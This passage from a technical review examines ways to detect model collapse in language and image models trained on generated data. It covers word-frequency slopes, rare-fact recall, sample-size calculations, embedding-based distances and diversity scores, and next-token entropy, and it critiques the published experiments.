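Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the word at rank *r*, counting from the most common, is roughly proportional to *r*<sup>−α</sup>, with α close to 1. On logarithmic scales the curve is close to a straight line, and α measures how steeply it falls. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) fits two lines, one for the core vocabulary and one for the extended vocabulary beyond a cutoff rank. The second line covers rarer words, but its slope is noisy in a small sample because it depends largely on words that occur once or twice.

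It isn't clear whether a steeper or a flatter curve signals a loss of rare content. One would expect a shrinking tail to make the curve steeper, and *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds steeper slopes in machine-written text than in comparable human text. The curves were very similar for single words, but the gap was wider for longer sequences. However, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat a falling exponent, which means a flatter curve, as the sign of a narrowing distribution. In their experiment with LLaMA-2-7B, the exponent α fell from 1.07 to 0.82 over ten generations.

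Deleting the rarest half of a vocabulary does not change the slope of the word-frequency curve for the remaining words. The curve gets steeper if the freed probability then goes mostly to the most common words, and flatter if it goes mostly to moderately common ones. A change in slope in either direction therefore deserves attention, but it needs to be read alongside a vocabulary count, because rare words can disappear without changing the slope.

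The slope is the hardest of the five estimates to turn into an alarm. A normal slope is weak evidence of health, since *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that even strings of random letters and spaces produce Zipf-like curves. The fitted slope also depends on which words are included. In the theoretical model of *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), the exponent of a closely related curve can shift by about 0.1 over several powers of ten in frequency.

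### Recall on a list of rare facts or names

The most direct test asks the model one question about each of *K* rare facts or named entities. If the model answers *c* of them correctly, its recall is *c*/*K*. One question can test a fact that would come up unprompted only once in 10,000 outputs, so this method needs far fewer outputs than sampling unprompted text. However, a model may still answer correctly about a fact it no longer mentions unprompted, and that fact could already be missing from the next training set.

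Testing a model only on questions it has already answered correctly creates a false decline. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and an evaluator keeps the 600 or so that it gets right. When the evaluator asks those questions again, the same model will get only about 60% of them right. The baseline should therefore come from a second round of answers to the kept questions.

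Asking every generation the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose recall on 100 facts falls from 60 to 52. With two unrelated sets of questions, chance alone would produce a fall this large about 13% of the time. With the same questions, the evaluator can see that ten answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If changes in both directions were equally likely, at least ten of the twelve would be from right to wrong only 1.9% of the time.

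### How many outputs are enough

The calculations below count each item at most once per output, so *p* is the fraction of outputs that contain the item. This keeps repeated mentions within an output from inflating the evidence.

If an item's frequency is *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *N* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*Np*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *Np* = ln 20, which is about 3. If the item doesn't appear in 3/*p* outputs, this is therefore evidence at the 95% level that its frequency is below *p*, but not proof that it has disappeared. For a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the test requires 30,000 outputs. If an evaluator checks 1,000 items that still have this frequency, about 50 will be absent from the sample by chance.

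Detecting that a known frequency has halved takes more data. Let μ be the expected number of occurrences if nothing has changed. The count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so its square root has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the value of μ. A one-sided 5% test that detects a real halving 80% of the time needs the two expected square roots to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations apart:

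√μ − √(μ/2) = 2.487/2, which gives μ ≈ 18.

With 18 expected occurrences, the alarm goes off when 11 or fewer are observed. Exact Poisson probabilities give a detection rate of 80.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. Keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% requires about 19.5 expected occurrences and an alarm at 12 or fewer.

| Question about one item | Expected occurrences needed | Outputs needed if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
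|---|---|---|
| Is its frequency below *p*? (none seen) | 3 | 30,000 |
| Has its frequency halved from a known *p*? | 18 | 180,000 |
| Has it halved, if the baseline comes from an equal sample? | 36 | 360,000 from each model |

The last row requires twice as many outputs because the baseline has its own sampling error. Few evaluators will generate 360,000 outputs to track a single word, so it makes sense to combine many items.

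Suppose a list has 1,000 items, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator draws 10,000 outputs. Each item has a 63% chance of appearing, so about 632 should turn up. If half of the items disappear and the rest become twice as common, the expected number falls to 432. Chance variation is only about 15 items, so the loss would be obvious, even though the listed items still occur 1,000 times in total. The evaluator could tell that many items had disappeared, but not which ones.

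### Prompts, length and temperature

A prompt about reptiles makes the model more likely to mention geckos, so changing the mix of prompts can look like a change in the model. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by using the same human-written openings in every generation. The openings were 64 tokens long by default, and the measured collapse was more pronounced with shorter ones. Long human prompts can therefore hide a loss by supplying some of the variety. A good anchor set includes short prompts and prompts on uncommon subjects, and the statistics should exclude the prompt text.

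Longer outputs give rare items more chances to appear, but they lower the type–token ratio. Guo, Shang and colleagues cut news summaries to 20 words, abstracts to 50 and stories to 150 before counting. Because some summaries were shorter than the limit, the average summary length after cutting still rose from 18.2 to 19.7 words between the first and sixth generations. By Heaps' law, this increase could have lowered the ratio by about 2% to 5%, but the ratio fell by 39%, so length explains little of the decline. When many outputs are shorter than the limit, it helps to report how many, because discarding them could remove one kind of content more than others.

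Temperature can have a much larger effect. If a model's next-token probabilities follow *r*<sup>−α</sup>, a temperature of *T* changes the exponent to α/*T*, which follows from the analysis in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026). With α = 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes the token at rank 1,000 about 19 times less likely relative to the top token. This exponent describes the model's choices in one context and differs from the slope for a whole corpus, but that slope also changes with temperature. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) found steeper word-frequency curves at lower temperatures in text from an older kind of neural network. At a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9, the slope matched that of Dickens's writing.

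An evaluator can sample the model at a temperature of 1 with no truncation to see what it has learned, and again with the settings used to produce training data to see what its successor will be trained on. The evaluator keeps the number of outputs, the length limit and the software the same, and gives each prompt its own seed. Measuring the unchanged baseline model twice shows how much the statistics vary by chance.

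### Measured losses over generations

Guo, Shang and colleagues trained the language model OPT-350M for six generations on each of three writing tasks. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model and was trained only on the previous generation's output. The researchers measured lexical diversity with distinct-3 and other word counts, syntactic diversity by the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences, and semantic diversity by the average distance between sentence embeddings. All values in the table are percentages.

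| Task | Measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Distinct-3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
| | Syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| | Semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Distinct-3 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 36.0 | 29.5 |
| | Syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.94 | 4.10 |
| | Semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 37.1 |
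| Stories | Distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 38.6 |
| | Syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| | Semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 42.5 |

Distinct-3 fell in every generation of every task, which makes it the most dependable warning of the three metrics. Syntactic diversity in the abstracts was above the human level at generation 3, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off. Semantic diversity barely changed, although the team noticed that sentences fitted together less well.

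They conclude that diversity falls most in creative tasks, but the comparison between tasks is unreliable because each had its own sampling settings, from a temperature of 0.3 for summaries to 0.7 for stories. The metrics also disagree. The type–token ratio fell most for stories, by 73% in total, compared with 50% for summaries and 45% for abstracts. But after the first generation, distinct-3 fell least for stories, by 13%, compared with 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. For stories, the team also tried discarding the fifth of the synthetic data that a classifier rated least grammatically acceptable. This made the decline considerably worse, probably because such filters favour common phrasing.

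Guo, Wu and Yiu studied larger models for longer, training LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B (about seven billion parameters each) for ten generations and repeating each condition five times. Each generation's model produced 50,000 passages, which they used to train a fresh copy of the original model. They sorted 50 types of sentence construction into four groups by frequency and measured each group's entropy. In LLaMA-2, the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy, and the most common group kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic syntactic patterns.

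They also tracked a fixed list of 200 English verbs, half of them irregular, which works like a recall list for grammar. Irregular forms declined by 3.1% after one generation, 11.2% after three and 42.7% after ten. Uncommon forms were lost first. By generation 3 the model was writing "wringed" for "wrung", but "went" was still correct 94% of the time at generation 10. Accuracy on COGS, a test of generalising to new combinations of words and structures, rose from 34% to 39% over the first three generations, then fell to 21% by generation 10. Irregular forms were therefore already declining while the COGS score was still rising. All the training text was sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p at 95%, so these figures reflect both what the models failed to learn and what the sampling settings removed.

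## Measuring the spread and shift of outputs in embedding space

Embeddings place similar items near each other even when their exact wording or pixels differ. Word counts, by contrast, treat "the cat slept" and "the cat dozed" as different text, and they don't work for images. An evaluator can therefore use embeddings to measure whether a model's outputs have moved away from a clean reference and whether they have become less varied. Either change can happen without the other, since outputs may shift without narrowing if the model starts writing more formally, or narrow with little change in their average if it loses uncommon content.

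### Distance from a reference

The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of two sets of vectors. (The covariance describes how far the vectors spread in each direction.) Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for generated images as the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which takes its vectors from an image-recognition network called Inception. If the outputs have mean *m* and covariance *C*, and the reference has *m*<sub>r</sub> and *C*<sub>r</sub>, the distance is

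‖*m* − *m*<sub>r</sub>‖² + Tr(*C* + *C*<sub>r</sub> − 2(*CC*<sub>r</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ in other ways. It also rises for reasons unrelated to variety. In Heusel and colleagues' tests, FID increased steadily as they added noise, blur or black rectangles to images.

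Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a function that scores the similarity of two items. With *x* and *x*′ from the reference and *y* and *y*′ from the model, its square is

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 E *k*(*x*, *y*),

where E is an average over random pairs. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself. For a kernel of the "characteristic" type, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains. But a small lost group has very little effect on it. If a model loses a group with share *p* and is otherwise unchanged, MMD² equals *p*² times its value between the lost group and everything else. For a group of 1%, that factor is 1/10,000.

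A classifier two-sample test trains a program to tell the two sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the steps in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The evaluator labels each item as reference or output, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, accuracy on *n* test items stays near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). If the classifier's true accuracy is 50% plus ε, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the difference with probability of about

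Φ((ε√*n* − 0.82)/√(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the test suits small datasets badly, because the items used for training can't also count towards the result.

Suppose embeddings have one dimension. In the reference data, 95% of items follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the other 5% follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. One model loses the rare group completely. Another keeps both groups but moves every item by 0.383, as a change of style might.

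The reference has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.327. Without the rare group, these become 0 and 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0.2² + 0.327² = 0.147. The distance for the shifted model is also 0.147 (0.383²). The MMD values use the kernel exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2).

| | Rare group lost | Everything shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| MMD² | 0.0027 | 0.024 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 52.4% | 57.3% |
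| Test items for an 80% chance of detection | 2,700 | 290 |

The Fréchet distance doesn't distinguish the two models, and the other two measures respond far more strongly to the shift. All three are poor alarms for the loss of rare content, because any general change of style can mask it. An evaluator who already knew which group to watch could count how often it appears, and finding no examples in 60 outputs would be good evidence of a decline.

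The classifier still helps identify which group to watch. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the items it labels most confidently. In this example, those labelled as reference data would come almost entirely from the lost group.

### Precision, recall and the Vendi score

Precision and recall separate the quality of outputs from their coverage of the reference. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the usual version, which draws a ball around each item, reaching to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of outputs that fall inside at least one ball around a reference item. Recall is the share of reference items that fall inside at least one ball around an output. A model that narrows to typical content can therefore gain precision while losing recall.

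Losing a group with share *p* lowers recall by at most *p*, so it helps to compute recall separately for reference items of each rare type. Even then, one strange output can hide the loss. *Rarity Score* (2022) explains that an isolated output has distant neighbours and so gets a very large ball. Suppose the model that lost its rare group produces 1,000 ordinary outputs and one stray output at 5. With *k* = 3, the stray's ball would reach from about 2.8 to 7.2 and cover most of the missing group. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes coverage, which draws the balls around reference items instead and counts those that contain at least one output. The stray would then count only for the reference items close to it.

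Recall also depends on whether similar outputs exist, but hardly on how many there are. In the clothing-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, typical bags became much rarer, but enough remained that recall would probably have stayed high.

The Vendi score measures the variety of outputs without comparing them to a reference. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes it as the effective number of distinct items in a sample. The evaluator chooses a similarity function, fills an *N* × *N* matrix with the similarities between *N* outputs, divides the matrix by *N* and finds its eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>. If the outputs form groups whose members are identical to each other and completely dissimilar to those of other groups, each nonzero eigenvalue equals one group's share of the outputs.

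Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the original score to a family with an adjustable order *q*:

(Σ λ<sub>i</sub><sup>*q*</sup>)<sup>1/(1−*q*)</sup>.

Lower orders give more weight to rare items. Order 1 is the original score, which is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. The score at infinite order depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The table gives the score at four orders for the 100 pet sentences, treating different animals as completely dissimilar.

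| Order | Human data | Generation 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.97 | 3.63 | −39% |
| 0.5 | 3.37 | 2.65 | −21% |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.13 | −7% |
| Infinite | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

Three of the seven animals had disappeared by generation 3. The original score barely reflects this loss, but a score of order 0.1 shows it clearly. However, low-order scores generally rise with small variations among similar items, so garbled text could raise them. Computing time also grows with the cube of *N*, which encourages evaluators to use small samples that may miss rare items.

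Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. In their comparison of image models, those with low Fréchet distances tended to memorise training images and produce near-copies of them, so a low FID is weak evidence of variety.

| Measure | Needs a reference | Effect of losing a distinct group with a small share *p* |
|---|---|---|
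| Fréchet distance | Yes | Rises roughly in proportion to *p*² |
| MMD² | Yes | Rises in proportion to *p*² |
| Classifier accuracy | Yes | At most *p*/2 above 50% |
| Precision | Yes | Little or none |
| Recall | Yes | Falls by at most *p*, and outliers can hide the loss |
| Vendi score, order 0.1 to 0.5 | No | Often large, if the embedding separates the group |
| Vendi score, order 1 | No | Small |

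Detecting a drop in the Vendi score requires a baseline. An earlier model generation can serve as one, although it may already have lost content.

### SIGMA: the log-determinant as a measure of spread

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, followed the spread of a language model's outputs for 50 generations. They embedded each response as a vector *v* of *m* = 384 numbers, then multiplied each vector by its own transpose and added up the results:

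*G* = Σ *v*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>.

Each eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub> of this 384 × 384 matrix measures how far the responses extend in one direction. The measure of spread is the log-determinant, which is the sum of ln λ<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose there are 100 vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, so the eigenvalues add up to 100. If the vectors are spread equally across both dimensions, the eigenvalues are 50 and 50 and the log-determinant is ln 2,500 = 7.8. With eigenvalues of 99 and 1, it is ln 99 = 4.6. If every response is identical, one eigenvalue is zero and the log-determinant is minus infinity. Gu and colleagues add δ = 0.001 to every eigenvalue to keep the log-determinant finite.

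The matrix grows in proportion to the number of responses *n*, which adds *m* ln *n* to the log-determinant. Doubling the number of responses would add 266. The main quantity that they track subtracts this effect:

*U* = ln det(*G* + δ*I*) − *m* ln *n*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The second quantity is for evaluators who embed only some of the responses. It allows for the worst case, in which the unseen responses add β to every eigenvalue:

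*B* = Σ ln(1 + λ<sub>i</sub>/(β + δ)).

Here β is the number of unseen responses, because no vector is longer than 1. This conservative bound makes no assumption about what the unseen responses contain. When many responses are unseen, β is much larger than most of the eigenvalues and *B* hardly changes.

The experiment used OPT-125m, the small model from the 2024 language-model experiment. In each generation, the model continued 1,000 passages of software documentation, and the next model trained only on the continuations. Each generation's training started from the base model in one version of the experiment and from the previous generation's weights in the other. The test prompts, sampling settings and embedding model stayed fixed. The table shows how far each quantity drifted from the base model.

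| Generation | *U*, restarting | *U*, weights carried over | *B*, weights carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 | −1 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 | −1 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 | −3 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 | −2 |
| 19 | −137 | −580 | +1,921 |
| 34 | −152 | −1,323 | +78 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 | +1 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 | −2 |

A drift of −151 means the geometric mean of the eigenvalues fell by about a third. A drift of −1,537 means it fell by about 98%. Carrying over the weights therefore narrowed the outputs far more.

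With restarts, nearly all the decline came in the first five generations. After that, *U* moved between −108 and −181 without a clear trend. If the outputs' extent along one of the 384 directions shrank to a tenth, *U* would fall by only 2.3, so these swings would hide the loss of a single small group.

Gu and colleagues interpret a falling *U* alongside a steady *B* as a sign of early collapse. They suggest that *B* jumped at generation 19 because the outputs had concentrated on a few templates. Their published values suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the sample size changed. If no responses are unseen, β is zero, and *U* and *B* differ only by *m* ln *n* and a constant, so changes in the gap between them show how the sample size changed. From generation 19 to generation 45, the gaps fit whole numbers of responses almost exactly, including 911 at generation 19, 455 at generation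 20, 52 at generation 34 and 3 at generation 35.

On this reading, *B* jumped because β had dropped to zero. The apparent recovery of *U* at generation 35 is also an artefact, because correcting for 3 responses instead of 52 raises *U* by about 1,100. The last five generations don't fit this pattern, so the large final decline is probably real.

The same calculation suggests that the version with restarts had no unseen responses. *U* and *B* agreed there, ending at −151 and −142, because they were almost the same measurement. Whether they agree may therefore depend more on how many responses the evaluator embedded than on the stage of collapse. Evaluators should report the number of usable responses with every value.

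The experiment also can't establish that *U* falls before quality does, because it didn't measure quality. Gu and colleagues deliberately excluded perplexity, and they report no task accuracy or human ratings. They did measure repetition. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.73 to 0.33 with restarts and from 0.72 to 0.25 with weights carried over. They also summed the squared shares of all phrases, an index that rises when a few phrases dominate. With weights carried over, the index rose from 0.0001 to 0.097, mostly after *U* had begun to fall. *U* therefore gave advance warning of this kind of repetition, but the models may already have been worse in other ways.

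### From new images to copied ones

Outputs can lose variety without moving closer to a common centre. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this in diffusion models with about 16 million parameters. For their main experiments, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and trained each model from scratch on only the previous model's images.

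A generalization score measures novelty as the average distance between each generated image and the nearest image in that model's training set. With a starting set of 32,768 real images, early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only reproduce their training images. The score fell almost exponentially, and faster when the starting set was smaller. With 1,024 images, the first model was already copying. Its images still looked good because they were nearly identical to real ones, but duplicates appeared in later generations.

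Shi and colleagues also estimated the entropy of each training set. This is a property of the images, unlike the entropy of a language model's token predictions. The estimate depends on ε(*x*), the distance from an image *x* to its nearest neighbour in the same set of *N* images:

entropy = constant + (*d*/*N*) Σ ln ε(*x*),

where *d* is the number of dimensions and the constant depends only on *d* and *N*. Training sets with higher entropy produced models with higher generalization scores, and the correlation between entropy and the logarithm of the score was 0.91. The total variance was a much weaker guide. It fell only slightly, while the average distance to the nearest neighbour became small within ten generations. The images had formed many tight clusters, but the clusters were still far apart.

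The entropy estimate is practical because a developer can compute it before training the next model. But the correlation partly follows from the definitions. If training images lie in tight clusters, even a new image correctly drawn from one of them will be close to a training image. A low generalization score alone therefore doesn't prove copying, although the matching pictures in Shi and colleagues' paper do support their interpretation.

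They also tested a remedy that selects training images far apart from one another. In one run where data accumulated, FID after eight generations was 44.7 with the remedy and 75.7 without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the method also tended to choose real images. On a dataset of faces, real images made up 65% of the selected set at generation 8, compared with 12.5% under random selection. They tracked FID as a measure of quality but set no alarm threshold or point of failure, so the study gives no lead time either.

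### Convergence among several models

Measuring one model at a time can miss a loss of variety across many models. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. At each step, the models read a random half of a shared collection, then each wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects, which was added to the collection. The collection began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, and by step 60, 90% of it was machine-written.

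At every step, the team embedded 40 answers from each of the three models and averaged the embeddings for each model. They then tracked the norm of the matrix of distances between the three averages, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's answers also became tightly clustered, and by the end all three models were listing mainstream adoption, institutional integration and market volatility in nearly the same words.

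No model was retrained, so the convergence came from shared reading material and is not model collapse as defined here. The matrix of averages can't show how varied each model's own answers are, so the separate plots of individual answers are needed for that. Wang and colleagues say that convergence is neither good nor bad in itself. Three models that agreed on a correct answer would produce the same pattern.

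### What the embedding leaves out

None of these measures can detect a difference that the embedding model does not encode. Suppose an embedding gives all five uncommon pets the same vector. The Vendi score of order 0.1 then falls only from 2.86 to 2.85 by generation 3, instead of from 5.97 to 3.63. The same three animals have disappeared, but the combined share of uncommon pets is almost unchanged.

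Text embeddings mostly represent meaning, so they can miss changes in wording and grammar. Wang and colleagues asked for single sentences so that they could compare content rather than structure. An evaluator who relied on embeddings alone would have missed the loss of varied phrasing that Guo, Shang and colleagues measured.

Repeating a measurement with a second embedding model helps show whether the result depends on the first. Shi and colleagues selected images using vectors from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, but calculated FID with Inception. They then calculated the Fréchet distance with DINO vectors as well, and their selection method improved both scores. If the embedding model changes partway through a series, the old and new values aren't comparable, so it makes sense to save the outputs and embed them all again with the new model.

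The most direct check is to remove a known group from human data and see whether the measure changes. Pasarkar and Dieng did this with simulated molecules, deleting every example of one shape and comparing Vendi scores of different orders before and after. For text, an evaluator could delete a dialect, a specialist topic or a set of rare names, then compare the change in the measure with the change from deleting the same number of items at random. If the two changes are about the same size, that combination of embedding and measure can't give early warning of the group's loss.

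## Warning signs inside the model: entropy, token probabilities and internal representations

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it generates a token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can see how likely a rare token is in a given context without sampling tens of thousands of outputs. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold the full probabilities, so these measurements are mostly practical for model developers and for users of open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

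### Four measurements on an anchor set

Here the anchor set is a list of *N* fixed passages, preferably written by people. The evaluator feeds every passage to each generation of the model and records the next-token probabilities, without letting the model continue the text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that models are consistently more confident on text they generated than on unseen text, so entropy measured on a model's own output can be misleadingly low. The passages also need to stay the same length, because entropy per token rises as generated text gets longer, according to earlier work described in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025).

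If *q*<sub>i</sub>(*w*) is the probability of token *w* after passage *i*, the average next-token entropy is

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>w</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub>(*w*) ln *q*<sub>i</sub>(*w*).

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequally a model divides its probability among *m* candidate tokens:

*G* = Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> |*q*<sub>j</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>| / (2*m* Σ<sub>j</sub> *q*<sub>j</sub>).

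The Gini coefficient is 0 when all *m* candidates are equally likely and 1 − 1/*m* when one has all the probability. The near-certain share is the fraction of passages after which the model gives one token a probability above 0.99. Gambetta and colleagues proposed these two measures as signs of collapse and calculate both from the 100 most likely tokens. The table applies the measures to three predictions, each with four candidates.

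| Probabilities | Entropy | Gini | Near-certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.85, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.62 | No |
| 0.994, 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.745 | Yes |

The near-certain share does not change when the top token's probability rises from 40% to 85%. The Gini coefficient can rise only slightly after that, because at 85% it is already close to its maximum of 0.75. Entropy falls by more than half at each step.

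Representation drift uses the model's internal vectors instead of its predictions. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang takes the vectors from the next-to-last layer, averages them over the anchor set to get one vector *z*<sub>g</sub> for generation *g*, and calculates

*S*<sub>g</sub> = (1/*W*) Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>*W*−1</sup> ‖*z*<sub>g−k</sub> − *z*<sub>g−k−1</sub>‖² / (‖*z*<sub>g−k−1</sub>‖² + ε),

where *W* is the number of recent generations to average over and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the average vector moves by a tenth of its length in a generation, that generation contributes 0.01.

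Zhang treats a fall in drift as the warning, on the theory that a collapsing model stops changing internally, but a model that has finished learning also stops changing. Averaging can also hide movement, since two groups of passages can shift in opposite directions and leave *z*<sub>g</sub> unchanged. The measure is meaningful only if each generation starts from related weights, because models trained from different random starting points can arrange the same information along different axes.

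None of the four measures is specific to rare content. If a model gives 1,000 rare tokens a probability of one millionth each, or 0.1% in total, removing all of them lowers the entropy by only about 0.01 nats. That is 0.3% of the 3.48 nats that GPT-2 had at the start of Zhang's test. When entropy halves, the model's probability has therefore become much more concentrated among common tokens. The model may also be losing rare content, but the evaluator has to check that separately, for example by adding up the probability of a fixed list of rare tokens.

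### Ten rounds with four open models

Gambetta and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B. Their human text came from Wikipedia, BBC news articles and abstracts of computational linguistics papers. In each of ten rounds, the model extended 1,000 human-written openings from 64 tokens to at most 128, then trained on the resulting documents for five passes. They ran each configuration three times.

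The near-certain share and the Gini coefficient, measured on 1,000 openings never used for training, both rose over the ten rounds in all four models. For example, after an opening from an abstract that ended with "In this", "paper" was the most likely next word in the original Llama2-7B, but other continuations had similar probabilities. By round 10, "paper" was far more likely than any other.

Their headline entropy figure is the entropy of word frequencies within each generated document, divided by the maximum possible for that number of different words. It therefore describes the text, not the model's predictions. For Llama2-7B, it fell by about 7.5% over ten rounds on the three sources combined, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short description, fell by about 23%.

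| Source of the openings | Fall in word entropy | Fall in HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Wikipedia | 8.7% | not the largest |
| BBC news | between the two | 16.3% |
| All three combined | 7.5% | 23% |

How much entropy falls is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. Training on Wikipedia text reduced entropy more than training on the combined data did, but reduced accuracy less. Training on human text alone did not reduce entropy, though accuracy still fell slightly.

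These experiments show that the internal measures change during collapse, but not that they change before the text visibly degrades. In the published examples, the model was already repeating "The church is a" to the end of the document by round 5. Gambetta and colleagues set no alarm threshold, so their results don't provide a lead time.

### Training on the documents that surprise the model

The same team used perplexity to choose training data. At each round, they used the current model to score every document in a pool of human and generated text, then trained on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity. The method doesn't require labels identifying the human documents. It kept word entropy about the same as training on random human documents did, gave slightly better HellaSwag accuracy, and produced the lowest Gini coefficients and shares of near-certain predictions of any method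 they tried.

The selection method seems to work mainly by finding human text. Nearly all the documents it selected were human-written, and most of the high-scoring generated ones that the paper lists came from the first two rounds. The pool began with 15,000 human documents and gained only 1,000 generated ones per round, so even a random draw at the end would have been about 60% human. Gambetta and colleagues didn't compare the method with a random draw from the mixed pool.

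Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested a closely related filter on data that contained no human text. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 documents per generation for six generations, and each successor trained on 40 of them. Choosing the 40 with the highest average next-token entropy gave 7% more distinct three-word sequences than choosing at random, a difference that chance could easily explain. After one round of training, the standard deviation of entropy across documents had dropped from 2.17 to 0.13, so ranking documents by entropy was almost the same as choosing them at random.

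Mitchell got better results with a filter that used only the text. It scored each document by how soon its word sequences stopped matching anything earlier in the same document, which penalises repeated phrases. This gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences than random selection. HellaSwag accuracy still fell from 72.9% to about 65% under every filter, so filtering by internal surprise or variety of phrasing did not prevent the drop.

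Perplexity scores may still provide a useful warning before retraining. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 human documents into tenths by perplexity, did the same with 10,000 generated ones, and trained a separate copy of Llama2-7B on each tenth. Models trained on lower-perplexity documents made more concentrated predictions, whether the documents were human or generated. A developer can therefore score a proposed training set with the current model and expect more concentrated predictions after retraining if the set's perplexity is unusually low.

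### Entropy as an alarm in *Silent Collapse*

Zhang claims most directly that internal measures give early warning. The main experiment trained a language model of about 30 million parameters on children's stories for 15 generations, with five random seeds. Average perplexity improved from 68.0 to 37.9 by generation 3, stayed near that level through generation 4, then rose to on the order of ten million by generation 14. Entropy on 2,000 anchor prompts fell from 4.52 to 2.19 nats by generation 4 and ended at 0.32.

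In the median run, the alarm set at half the starting entropy went off at generation 4, and perplexity passed the failure point of five times its minimum at generation 6. Perplexity was still close to its minimum when the alarm went off, so the alarm gave early warning in these runs.

However, the timing may simply reflect the data mix. The planned share of synthetic text rose by 25 percentage points per generation, from 0% at generation 0 to 100% at generation 4, and stayed there. The alarm therefore went off in the first generation trained without any real text. A developer who kept a record of the data mix would have had the same warning without measuring entropy.

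The GPT-2 run is less favourable, since its lead time shrinks from three generations to none if failure is defined as performing worse than the original model. The right definition depends on how much loss of performance a developer can tolerate, so further measurement would not settle it.

The false alarm in the parallel run with 10% real text is also a concern, because mixing in real text is a fairly common safeguard. Entropy in that run fell to 1.69, while perplexity ended at 29.7.

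### Reading entropy and loss together

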